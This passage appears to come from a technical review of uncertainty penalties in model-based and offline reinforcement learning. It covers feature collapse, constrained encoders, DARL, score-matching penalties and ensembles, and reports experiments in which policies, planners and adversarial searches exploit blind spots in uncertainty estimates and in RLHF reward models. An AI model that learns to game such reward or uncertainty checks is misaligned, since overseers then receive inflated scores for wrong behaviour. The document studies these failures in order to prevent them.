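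A short step that moves the features far is not itself feature collapse, but it can end at a collapsed input. If the novel state began 10 units from every recorded state, it is still more than 9.9 units away after a step of 0.08. If its features now match those of a recorded state, the encoder has merged two distant inputs. A lower bound L1 of 0.35 would prevent this by keeping the features at least about 3.5 units apart. When the penalty is a distance to recorded features, a large enough lower bound therefore guards against both feature collapse at the original state and short steps to a collapsed input.

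Oversensitivity can occur without collapse if the uncertainty score can be low at features unlike any recorded ones. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to two equal clusters has its highest density midway between them, where there may be no data.

### Images altered to look familiar

*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) tested three constrained methods, SNGP, DUQ and DUE, by using an optimizer to search for inputs to which they assign low uncertainty. DUE is the deep kernel method that van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2021.

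The models were trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on house numbers from SVHN. A model rejected an image if its confidence in its top class was below 0.9. The optimizer altered each image to raise that confidence, within a limit meant to keep the change too small to notice. The table gives the share of images rejected.

| Method | Unaltered | Limit 0.016 | Limit 0.031 | Limit 0.063 |
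|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DUQ | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| DUE | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

DUE looks robust here, but it did worst in another test, where models trained on handwritten digits were given letters from NotMNIST. At a limit of 0.1, its rejection rate fell from 0.69 to 0.01. SNGP's rate fell from 0.80 to 0.17, and DUQ's fell only from 0.98 to 0.78.

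The encoder for the digits was LeNet-5, which has no skip connections, so spectral normalization gave it no lower bound. That might explain why DUE failed on the letters, but it can't explain why SNGP failed on the house numbers, where the encoder was a ResNet-18.

The true rejection rates under attack may also be lower than the reported ones. A higher limit allows every change that a lower limit allows, so a perfect search would never leave more images rejected at the higher limit. But DUE's rejection rate rose slightly when the limit increased from 0.031 to 0.063. The rate for an ordinary ensemble, which was tested with a weaker search, rose from 0.39 to 0.76 as the limit increased. The optimizer must have missed some changes that would have worked.

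The test allowed only tiny changes, so it mainly tests for oversensitivity. It also measures confidence rather than distance in feature space. SNGP computes confidence by first dividing its classification score by a factor that grows with the Gaussian process's variance. With two classes, a score of 2.2 and a factor of 1 give a confidence of 0.9, as do a score of 4.4 and a factor of 2. An altered image can therefore pass the confidence threshold while its variance is still high, and a penalty based on the variance alone would remain large.

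DUQ has a similar problem because Zeng and colleagues rescaled its outputs to add up to 1. An image with a similarity of 0.01 to one class centroid and 0.0001 to each of the other nine is far from all ten, but its rescaled confidence is 0.92. The experiment shows that constrained models can become confident about unfamiliar images after a short search, but not how many of those images had the features of training images.

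### What carries over to a policy

A policy has less control over its inputs than this optimizer had. The optimizer could adjust all 3,072 numbers in an SVHN image. ANYmal's policy sets twelve joint targets, and the robot's body and the floor determine which states follow. Even if a policy could produce a pattern that depended on exact pixel values, sensor noise might destroy it. The optimizer also tailored its change to each image, whereas a single policy has to work in every state.

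In other respects, a policy has more freedom than the image search had. Its actions are often direct inputs to the penalty's encoder, and it can set them to any value the motors allow. The image search made ten updates within a limit too narrow for the long steps that collapse requires. Policy training can make many thousands of updates, and only the motors and the dynamics limit how far the policy moves. On a real robot, collapse is therefore probably a greater danger than oversensitivity.

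Tightening L2 helps against small disturbances, at least when the constraint is on the policy network. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) found that policies with smaller Lipschitz bounds were more robust to noise and targeted attacks, both in a pendulum swing-up task and in the video game Pong. Spectral normalization was so conservative that it severely reduced performance when there was no attack, but a more flexible kind of constrained layer avoided this loss. These results don't involve L1.

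Planners provide some evidence that a search can find misleadingly familiar outcomes by changing only the actions. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* tested this by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. On Wall, a task that requires steering through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds. It then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60, even though the plans' predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds.

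A distance penalty would not have flagged the bad plans. Among problems that an earlier plan had solved, the distance from a later plan's final predicted features to the nearest training features had an AUROC of 0.47 for detecting failure, and 0.46 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Only 3% of the actions there were outside the range of the training data, so limiting actions to that range left the share of lost problems unchanged.

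But the failures on Wall came from a mistake in the training data, not from feature collapse. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The planner later lost 52% of the problems it had solved, and fine-tuning the model on corrected positions reduced that to 5%. A bi-Lipschitz encoder would have kept the intended and actual outcomes apart, but the planner only had the model's prediction of the intended one.

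The same limitation affects any policy that trains inside a latent space. The encoder processes only the starting observations, so constraining it doesn't limit how the model's later predictions move the features.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated tasks and measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five networks. When 50-step rollouts began in unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level of familiar states, even as the predicted body positions kept moving further from those in the simulator. The model also systematically overestimated rewards.

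Berger and colleagues attribute this to predicted features tending to drift toward well-recorded regions, though they call their evidence for the drift qualitative. In a comparison model that predicted joint readings directly, an unfamiliar rollout became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone can't solve the problem. No policy in these experiments was optimized to lower the uncertainty, so a policy trained against it could receive an undeservedly low penalty even without optimization toward one.

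### DARL's random encoder

*DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) trained offline reinforcement learning policies with an uncertainty estimate from a spectrally normalized encoder, a small residual network with fixed random weights. The encoder turns each state-action pair into fewer than ten numbers, and the uncertainty is based on the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest recorded pair.

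Keeping the weights random removes one cause of collapse, because the encoder never learns which readings were redundant in the log. It also lets DARL encode the whole dataset once and build an index for fast searches.

DARL, which has no dynamics model, uses uncertainty to lower its value estimates instead of subtracting it from the reward. Its value networks predict many possible returns for each action, and it drops the highest ones before averaging, dropping more where the uncertainty is higher. For example, if the predictions are 60, 80 and 100, dropping the highest lowers the average from 80 to 70. The number dropped has a fixed maximum, so beyond a certain distance from the data, moving further away doesn't increase the penalty.

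The method did well on D4RL, where a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. It averaged about 80 across 15 datasets for three simulated robots, and scored best or nearly best on most of them. The results on harder tasks with a robotic hand were mixed. On twirling a pen, using human demonstrations, DARL scored 70.4, compared with 55.8 for CQL, a standard offline method. On opening a door, DARL scored 2.3 and CQL 9.1.

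### Why DARL's encoder must leave gaps

Zhang and colleagues state a lower bound for their encoder of (1 − α) raised to the number of residual layers. The bound can't hold for the whole encoder, because the output has fewer dimensions than the input. The input, a state and action together, has 14 dimensions for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 23 for HalfCheetah. Even with nine features, every point in Hopper's input space has at least 5 independent directions along which the features don't change to first order. For HalfCheetah, there are at least 14. Because the encoder uses ReLU, it is linear within each patch of input space, so the features there don't change at all along these directions.

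A defender of DARL could reply that the policy chooses only the action, while the state is fixed. Hopper's action has three numbers, and a random encoder with nine features will usually respond to small changes in all three. Fixing the state therefore rules out many of the input changes that the encoder could miss, judging by the dimension count alone.

A novel action can still have the same features as a recorded action from another state. For example, if an encoder's only feature is f(s,a) = s + a, action 1 in state 0 has the same feature value as action 0 in state 1. If the log contains only the second pair, the first gets no penalty, even though the two may have different outcomes.

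With only nine features, a novel pair can also appear too close to many recorded pairs. A random linear map to nine features shrinks a given difference to less than a third of its typical mapped length about once in 1,800 draws. With a million recorded pairs, a novel pair would on average appear at least three times too close to more than 500 of them. Most of those would still be too far away to affect the nearest-neighbor distance, but a policy optimized for a low penalty needs only a few that are close enough.

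### Why good returns leave the question open

DARL's policy training includes a second safeguard. Its objective subtracts the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one, a technique called behavior cloning. This term is computed on raw actions, so it pulls the policy toward the recorded action even along directions that the encoder ignores. A good return could therefore come from behavior cloning even if the encoder still ignores those directions.

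A version of DARL without the uncertainty-based dropping reached expert level on the datasets that contained expert behavior. The dropping improved results on other datasets, which suggests that the uncertainty estimate is useful. But the experiments didn't compare DARL with a version that used an unconstrained encoder, so the benefit of spectral normalization is unknown.

Other methods achieve similar returns without a distance-preserving encoder. *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DURL, which uses a learned density model and disagreement among value networks. The table compares DURL with DARL and with TD3-BC, the behavior-cloning method that supplies DARL's policy objective. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the "replay" data contain all the experience collected while training that policy.

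| Dataset | TD3-BC | DARL | DURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 48.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 58.5 | 63.7 | 92.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 84.2 | 84.5 | 98.5 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 44.8 | 59.6 | 66.4 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.3 | 96.7 | 103.6 |
| Walker2d, replay | 73.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 |

DURL's average over the same 15 datasets was 84.5, slightly above DARL's, although the scores come from separate papers, so small differences mean little. A high return is therefore weak evidence about the encoder.

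Zhang and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimate directly, by adding random noise to recorded Hopper actions. The estimate rose noticeably at a noise scale of 0.1, while an ensemble's did not. But random noise almost always includes some change that the encoder detects, whereas a policy can learn to avoid those changes.

### Recent policies trained with feature-based uncertainty

Several studies since 2024 come close to testing a constrained encoder against a policy. In most of them, the policy is a language model and a reward model scores its answers.

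In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added SNGP to a reward model that compares pairs of answers. When the reward model's uncertainty was above a threshold, a slower, more accurate language model judged the pair instead. In the run that used the judge most, the judge handled 18% of the comparisons, and the resulting policy won 29.8% of its contests on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. A policy trained with a similar number of randomly chosen judgments won 28.5%, and one trained without the judge won 28.1%.

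The uncertainty was therefore somewhat useful during training, but the policy was not penalized for it. There was still some pressure to exploit it, because an answer with an undeservedly high score and low uncertainty was never sent to the judge, and training reinforced it. Xu and colleagues compared the final policies and did not test whether the uncertainty became less accurate as the policy changed. They also normalized only the output layers of the network's blocks, which is not enough to establish a lower bound.

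Other methods penalize the policy but don't use a distance-preserving encoder. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an answer's features lie from a reference point, scaled by how much the features varied before reinforcement learning began. This resembles DDU with a single Gaussian, and feature collapse would lower the penalty in the same way.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) bases its penalty on the difference between the average features of the policy's answers and those of reference answers. It proves that this is less conservative than penalizing each answer separately. But if two unusual answers differ from the reference in opposite directions, their differences cancel in the average, and the penalty can be zero even without feature collapse.

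*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study outside language modeling, uses a DUE-style encoder with a bi-Lipschitz constraint. It rewards an agent for visiting uncertain states so that the agent collects informative data. Collapse would have the opposite effect there, because the agent would overlook a novel state that seemed familiar. The results therefore can't show whether a policy trained to avoid uncertainty would find novel states that the encoder represents as familiar.

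The distance-preserving loss in *ATLAS* is a softer constraint. Adding it to LeWM raised planning success from 58.0% to 71.8% on a two-room navigation task, and by smaller amounts on two others. But Fang and colleagues also tested a loss that controls the overall distribution of the features rather than the distances between them, and that loss alone achieved 73.9% on the two-room task. The planner minimized only the predicted distance to the goal, so its objective did not reward making novel states look familiar.

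No published study appears to have trained a policy against a penalty from a bi-Lipschitz encoder, then checked whether the penalty still matched the true error.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The torque experiment proposed earlier would show whether feature collapse causes exploitation. A further experiment would have to test whether constraining the encoder prevents that exploitation. Hopper would suit this test because an encoder can easily preserve all 14 of its inputs and the simulator can supply the true outcome of any action.

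Researchers would start with a log in which one joint's command always depended on the other readings, so that a trained encoder had a reason to drop it. They would then train policies against five versions of the same nearest-neighbor penalty:

| Penalty computed from | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A residual encoder with 64 features and no constraint | Shows whether collapse occurs and a policy exploits it |
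| The same encoder with α = 0.1 in each of ten blocks | Tests a constraint that meets the conditions of the proof |
| The same encoder with a spectral norm cap of 3 | Tests a typical published setting |
| The α = 0.1 encoder, reduced to nine features | Tests the effect of reducing dimension |
| The 14 scaled inputs, with no encoder | Provides a reference without feature collapse |

The controls would be the same as in the torque experiment, with correct values at the end of every imagined rollout and no behavior cloning. The researchers would also repeat the training with several higher and lower values of λ.

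At regular intervals during training, they would save the state-action pairs each policy visited in the model. For each pair, they would measure the penalty, the true error, and the distance to the nearest pair in the dataset, in both input space and feature space. They would also run the policy in the simulator and count the starting states from which it had once succeeded but now failed. This adapts the test in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* from planning rounds to policy updates.

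The most informative measurement would be the ratio of feature distance to input distance. If optimization finds collapsed directions, this ratio should fall during training to well below its value for random inputs equally far from the data. With α = 0.1 and ten blocks, it can't fall below 0.35. The experiment would show whether a policy gets close to that limit and whether the remaining penalty is enough to stop it.

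Adding a little noise to the visited inputs would help distinguish the two failures. If the features have collapsed, the penalty should stay low, because they hardly respond to changes in the directions that matter and nearby inputs look familiar too. If the features are oversensitive, the noise should often move them off the familiar cluster and sharply raise the penalty.

The researchers should also compute each encoder's penalty on the pairs that the other policies visited. A constrained encoder may give high penalties to all the inputs that a policy exploited in an unconstrained one, which would be a good detection result. But the policy trained against the constrained encoder might have found different inputs with low penalties and large errors. The constraint would then have changed which inputs a policy could exploit without preventing exploitation. If the policy with the raw-input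 penalty also failed, the likely cause would be λ or the choice of input distance, not the encoder.

A version with camera images would need a better measure of novelty than pixel distance. The simulator's true positions could provide one, as they did for Fang and colleagues, but only for the quantities the simulator tracks.

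## Penalties that do not rely on the collapsed features

A designer can also leave the encoder unconstrained and compute the penalty from something other than its features. Exploitation requires an encoder that merges a novel input with a familiar one and a penalty that depends on the input only through the merged features. Each method below weakens one of these conditions, and each has its own gaps.

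### A penalty on the raw inputs

Suh and colleagues measure distance between raw state-action pairs, so no encoder can hide a change from the penalty. For a pair x and recorded pairs xᵢ, their smoothed squared distance is

d²(x) = −σ² log ∑ᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) + constant

where σ sets the amount of smoothing. As σ shrinks, d² approaches half the squared distance to the nearest recorded pair.

Computing d² exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset, which had a million points in the cart-pole experiment by Suh and colleagues. A network could learn to predict the distance, but computing each training target takes the same pass, and they could not train such a network to perform well in a reasonable time.

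Even an accurate prediction of the penalty might not be enough, because a gradient-based planner uses the penalty's slope. If an estimate differs from the true penalty by 0.01 cos(1000x), its slope can be off by 10 even though its value is never off by more than 0.01.

They therefore train a network to output the slope directly. Adding Gaussian noise of scale σ to the recorded pairs turns them into a smooth density p, and d² equals −σ² log p up to a constant. The gradient of log p, called the score, points toward the data. The network learns it by score matching:

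1. Take a recorded pair x and add noise of scale σ to get x′.
2. Train the network to output (x − x′)/σ², which points from x′ back to x.
3. Repeat across the dataset with a range of noise scales.

Many recorded pairs could have produced the same x′, so the network learns the average of the directions from x′ back to those pairs, which is the score. The planner adds the weighted score to the gradient of the reward.

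This training removes the incentive for an encoder to collapse. In case A, every recorded x₂ is 0, so a dynamics model can ignore x₂ without increasing its error. The noise moves x₂ away from 0, and the score network must output −x₂/σ² to undo the change. For example, with σ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1, the target is −2.5. A network that ignored x₂ would get nearly every example wrong.

However, the network learns about x₂ only as far out as the noise reaches. In the D4RL experiments, the largest noise scale was 0.2 in normalized units. An input at distance 3 is 15 noise scales away, so training would almost never produce one. A planner that starts near the data enters the trained region first, but a large step could jump past it. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the exact distance, not to a learned approximation.

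They also bound the model's true error e. If xᵢ is the recorded pair nearest to x, and L is the greatest rate at which the error changes with distance, then

e(x) ≤ e(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖

A designer who knew L could use it to choose λ. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating L from how the error differs between recorded pairs, but this estimate can be too low, which a policy can exploit. In case A, the error is zero at every recorded input, so the estimate of L is 0, even though the true error t² is rising at a rate of 6 by t = 3.

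In the hardest test, a planner had to move a dot to a goal by proposing 15 control images of 32 × 32 pixels each, or 15,360 numbers in total. The table compares the planner's predicted cost with the cost it achieved.

| Penalty and search | Expected cost | Achieved cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, gradient search | 0.8 | 1,862 |
| Learned score, gradient search | 88 | 125 |
| Ensemble, gradient search | 4,032 | 1,380 |
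| Ensemble, random sampling | 2,245 | 2,902 |

Without a penalty, the planner produced unrealistic images that exploited the way the cost was calculated. With the learned score, the expected and achieved costs stayed close. The plans made with the ensemble penalty already had high costs inside the model. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure of the gradient search to local minima and the failure of the sampling search to the large number of variables. The results therefore show the advantage of a penalty that a planner can minimize, but not that the ensemble's penalty was too low.

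On D4RL, the method scored higher than *MOPO* on seven of nine datasets, including 109.2 against 23.7 on one Hopper dataset. But *MOPO*'s scores depend heavily on tuning, and on one Walker2d dataset the method scored only 36.2, compared with 75.3 for plain imitation. The method was also tested on a real robot that pushed a box, with only 750 transitions of training data. The distances between the tracking markers on the box are fixed, and predictions preserved them only when made with the penalty.

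Measuring raw distance also counts irrelevant changes as novelty. Suh and colleagues note that their penalty discourages extrapolation even where the networks would extrapolate well, so a robot would still be penalized for walking on the green floor. Their planner also needs one to two seconds per iteration, which is too slow for a robot that receives fifty commands a second. A trained policy would need this computation only during training. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) trains a policy with a related penalty, which comes from a separate network that learns which actions the dataset contains.

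### An autoencoder on pretrained features

Distances between raw camera images mean little. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, instead extend DINO-WM, a world model that converts images to features with DINOv2 and learns only to predict how those features change. DINOv2's weights stay fixed while the world model trains on the robot's recordings, so the encoder can't learn to drop whatever was redundant in them. This weakens the first premise. Keeping the weights fixed also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning DINOv2 on narrow data made its features worse at recognizing other domains.

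The novelty detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short, slightly random code and then rebuilds the input from the code. It trains on the features of the same images as the world model, so it should rebuild unfamiliar features poorly. The planner samples action sequences and minimizes

distance from the final predicted features to the goal + w × (sum of the reconstruction errors along the way)

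where w is the weight of the penalty.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can serve as a penalty that reflects the information its code loses. Suppose an autoencoder received the raw inputs of case A, kept only x₁ in its code, and always rebuilt x₂ as 0. Its squared error at (1, t) would be t², which equals the model's true error. With λ = 1, the policy would stop at the best choice, t = 0.5. Using the reconstruction error as the penalty differs from using a reconstruction loss to train an encoder, where the penalty is still a distance between features.

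But the autoencoder in this method receives DINOv2's features rather than the image. If DINOv2 gives two images the same features, both get the same reconstruction error, so the second premise still holds.

Jing and Boularias tested the detector on simulated tasks with deliberately small training sets. They measured how far the material ended up from its goal arrangement. The penalty reduced this distance from 0.391 to 0.362 for a pile of grains, from 1.394 to 1.014 for a rope, and from 9.228 to 5.372 for a cloth. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and those with the penalty use the best of several weights for that task. For the cloth, the distance varied erratically between 5.4 and 8.2 as the weight increased, although every weight gave a better result than no penalty. For the grains, the smallest weight made the result worse. Jing and Boularias didn't check whether the penalty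 was high where the model's predictions were wrong.

The detector also receives only predicted features, so the reconstruction error is low if the model wrongly predicts a familiar outcome, as with the density scores in the UNISafe car experiment. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* tested several novelty scores of this kind, including Jing and Boularias's, on plans optimized without a penalty. The best AUROC for telling failed plans from successful ones was 0.56 on the Wall task and 0.63 on the cube task.

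### Reading the action back from the prediction

The same paper proposes a penalty that compares the prediction with the planned action. Its world models predict one step for every block of five actions. A small network learns from the recordings to infer the sum of the five actions from the features before and after the block. During planning, this network infers the sum from the predicted features, and the penalty is the squared difference between the inferred and planned sums.

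This round-trip check weakens the second premise, because the penalty now depends directly on the action. On Wall, the check raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.76, and the share of problems that the planner solved and then lost fell from 52% to 10%. On the cube task, success rose from 0.64 to 0.79. The check can hurt when the planner rarely loses problems it has solved. On one block-pushing task, where the planner lost only 6% of them, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

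Checking only the sum of the actions can miss differences between sequences, because actions of 3, −3, 0, 0 and 0 have the same sum as five zeros. Checking each action separately would often penalize good plans. On a navigation task, a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

The check also can't detect a collapsed state. If ANYmal's foot jams and the encoder drops the torque reading, the model predicts a normal step from a normal command. The prediction matches the command, so there is no penalty.

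### A layer that has collapsed less

Jimenez and Katzfuss keep the trained network and read uncertainty from an earlier layer, which may still have differences that the last one has lost. Their method, called probabilistic skip connections, has four steps:

1. Exclude layers where the ratio of within-class to total variation is below 0.2.
2. Among the remaining layers, choose the one where assigning each image to the nearest class average is most accurate.
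3. Project that layer's features onto fewer dimensions, keeping the directions in which the training features vary most.
4. Fit a Gaussian to each class and treat low density as high uncertainty.

This raised the AUROC of VGG-16 from 0.93 to 1.0 without retraining when handwritten digits were the familiar data and clothing the unfamiliar. ResNet-18 scored 0.99 with or without the method, and also with spectral normalization, so that comparison is not very informative. In the *ATLAS* experiments, distance in an intermediate layer predicted failure much better than distance in the final features, which gives some reason to expect a similar benefit in planning.

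The method weakens the first premise only if the chosen layer keeps the difference that a policy could exploit, and the layer selection can't detect whether it does. In case A, x₂ is 0 in all the training data, so a layer that keeps x₂ can have the same variation ratio as one that drops it. If the chosen layer represents x₂ along its own direction, the training features don't vary in that direction, so the projection discards it and causes collapse itself.

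Jimenez and Katzfuss show that the projection barely changes accuracy and leaves the variation ratio above 0.2, but they computed both from familiar data. They tested only classifiers and left reinforcement learning to future work. A dynamics model has no classes, so it would need a different rule for choosing the layer.

### Ensembles with shared and separate encoders

Both premises hold for an ensemble whose members share an encoder, while separate encoders weaken the second.

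Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, express what sharing gives up as an equation. Let θ be the weights of the encoder, φ the weights that differ between members of a shared-encoder ensemble, and Y the prediction for an input x. If both sets of weights could vary, the epistemic uncertainty would be

I(Y; θ, φ | x) = I(Y; θ | x) + I(Y; φ | x, θ)

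where I is mutual information. The first term is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which encoder is right. An ensemble with one encoder has only one value of θ, so it can't express this term, however many members it has.

The equation doesn't give the size of the missing term, and the paper's experimental results are mixed. In its method, the ensemble members share a network and differ mainly in how strongly they weight its features. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN with a Wide ResNet, this shared version had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.960 for fully separate networks. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the shared version did slightly better, at 0.826 against 0.818. It did worse on pretrained image transformers, but there the separate networks weren't fully independent, because they had all started from the same pretrained weights.

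An ensemble can still help when its members share an encoder. On Wall, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* penalized disagreement among five predictors that used the same fixed encoder, and the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.61. The failures there came from the predictors rather than the features, so disagreement among the predictors could reveal them.

The value of separate encoders depends on how often they discard the same things. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, measured this for pairs of image classifiers:

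1. Record the first network's features for a photograph.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the first network gives it nearly the same features.
3. Do this for many photographs, then measure how similar the second network's features are for the photographs and the altered noise.

A score of 1 means that the second network's features also match. For two ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights, the scores were 0.61 and 0.56, depending on which network came first. On ordinary photographs, the two networks' features had a similarity of 0.97. Two networks can therefore represent familiar data almost identically but differ considerably in what they ignore, which is a reason to use separate encoders.

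Nanda and colleagues also searched for inputs that the first network merged with a photograph and the second kept as far from it as possible. The scores fell below 0.1. Training a policy against an ensemble penalty would instead search for inputs that every member merges, which the study did not look for. Its altered images also started as noise, so they are weak evidence about inputs that a robot could produce.

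Training can make the blind spots more alike. When both networks learned to resist small adversarial changes, the score rose to about 0.93.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to compare networks with people. They generated images and sounds that produced nearly the same activations in a network as natural ones. People often could not recognize those that matched the network's late layers, and the ones they failed to recognize also tended to be hard for other networks to recognize. Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have idiosyncratic invariances in addition to those the task requires.

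Separate encoders can expose the idiosyncratic kind, but probably not the loss of ANYmal's torque reading, which was redundant for every member.

Five separate encoders like ANYmal's would have 1,280 features in total for 1,824 inputs, so at every point the input could change in at least 544 independent directions without changing any of these features to first order. Eight encoders would have enough features to avoid this, but nothing in their training would make them respond to changes in different directions.

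*Helping or Herding?* measured how much separate pretraining helps when optimizing against an ensemble of reward models. A language model generated many summaries of a text, and the ensemble selected the one with the highest average reward. The selected summaries beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. Reward models that shared pretraining also scored one another's top choices too highly.

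Most of this benefit came from averaging the rewards. Subtracting their standard deviation as an uncertainty penalty made little difference. Large errors could also remain. When a policy trained against the separately pretrained ensemble to give helpful answers, about half of its answers became lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. The paper suggests that all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data.

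Gillis and Trappenberg suggest combining the two approaches in a small ensemble of separate SNGP or DDU networks. Each encoder would have some protection against collapse, and disagreement among the networks could reveal some of what an individual encoder missed.

The table compares the alternatives. None of the tests in its last column measured whether the encoder had merged the inputs that the policy or planner chose.

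| Penalty | What it uses | What it can miss | Tested against an optimizing policy or planner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Raw states and actions | Inputs beyond the training noise, and how much a change matters | Yes, with planners |
| Autoencoder with DINO-WM | Predicted image features | Anything DINOv2 drops, and wrong predictions that look familiar | Yes, on five scenes per task |
| Round-trip check | Planned actions and predicted features | Collapsed states, and actions that cancel within a block | Yes, on three world models |
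| Probabilistic skip connections | Features from an earlier layer | Anything that layer or the projection drops | No |
| Ensemble with a shared encoder | Disagreement about shared features | Anything the encoder drops | Yes, including ANYmal's policy |
| Ensemble with separate encoders | Disagreement between whole networks | Anything all the encoders drop, and errors they share | Yes, including language models |
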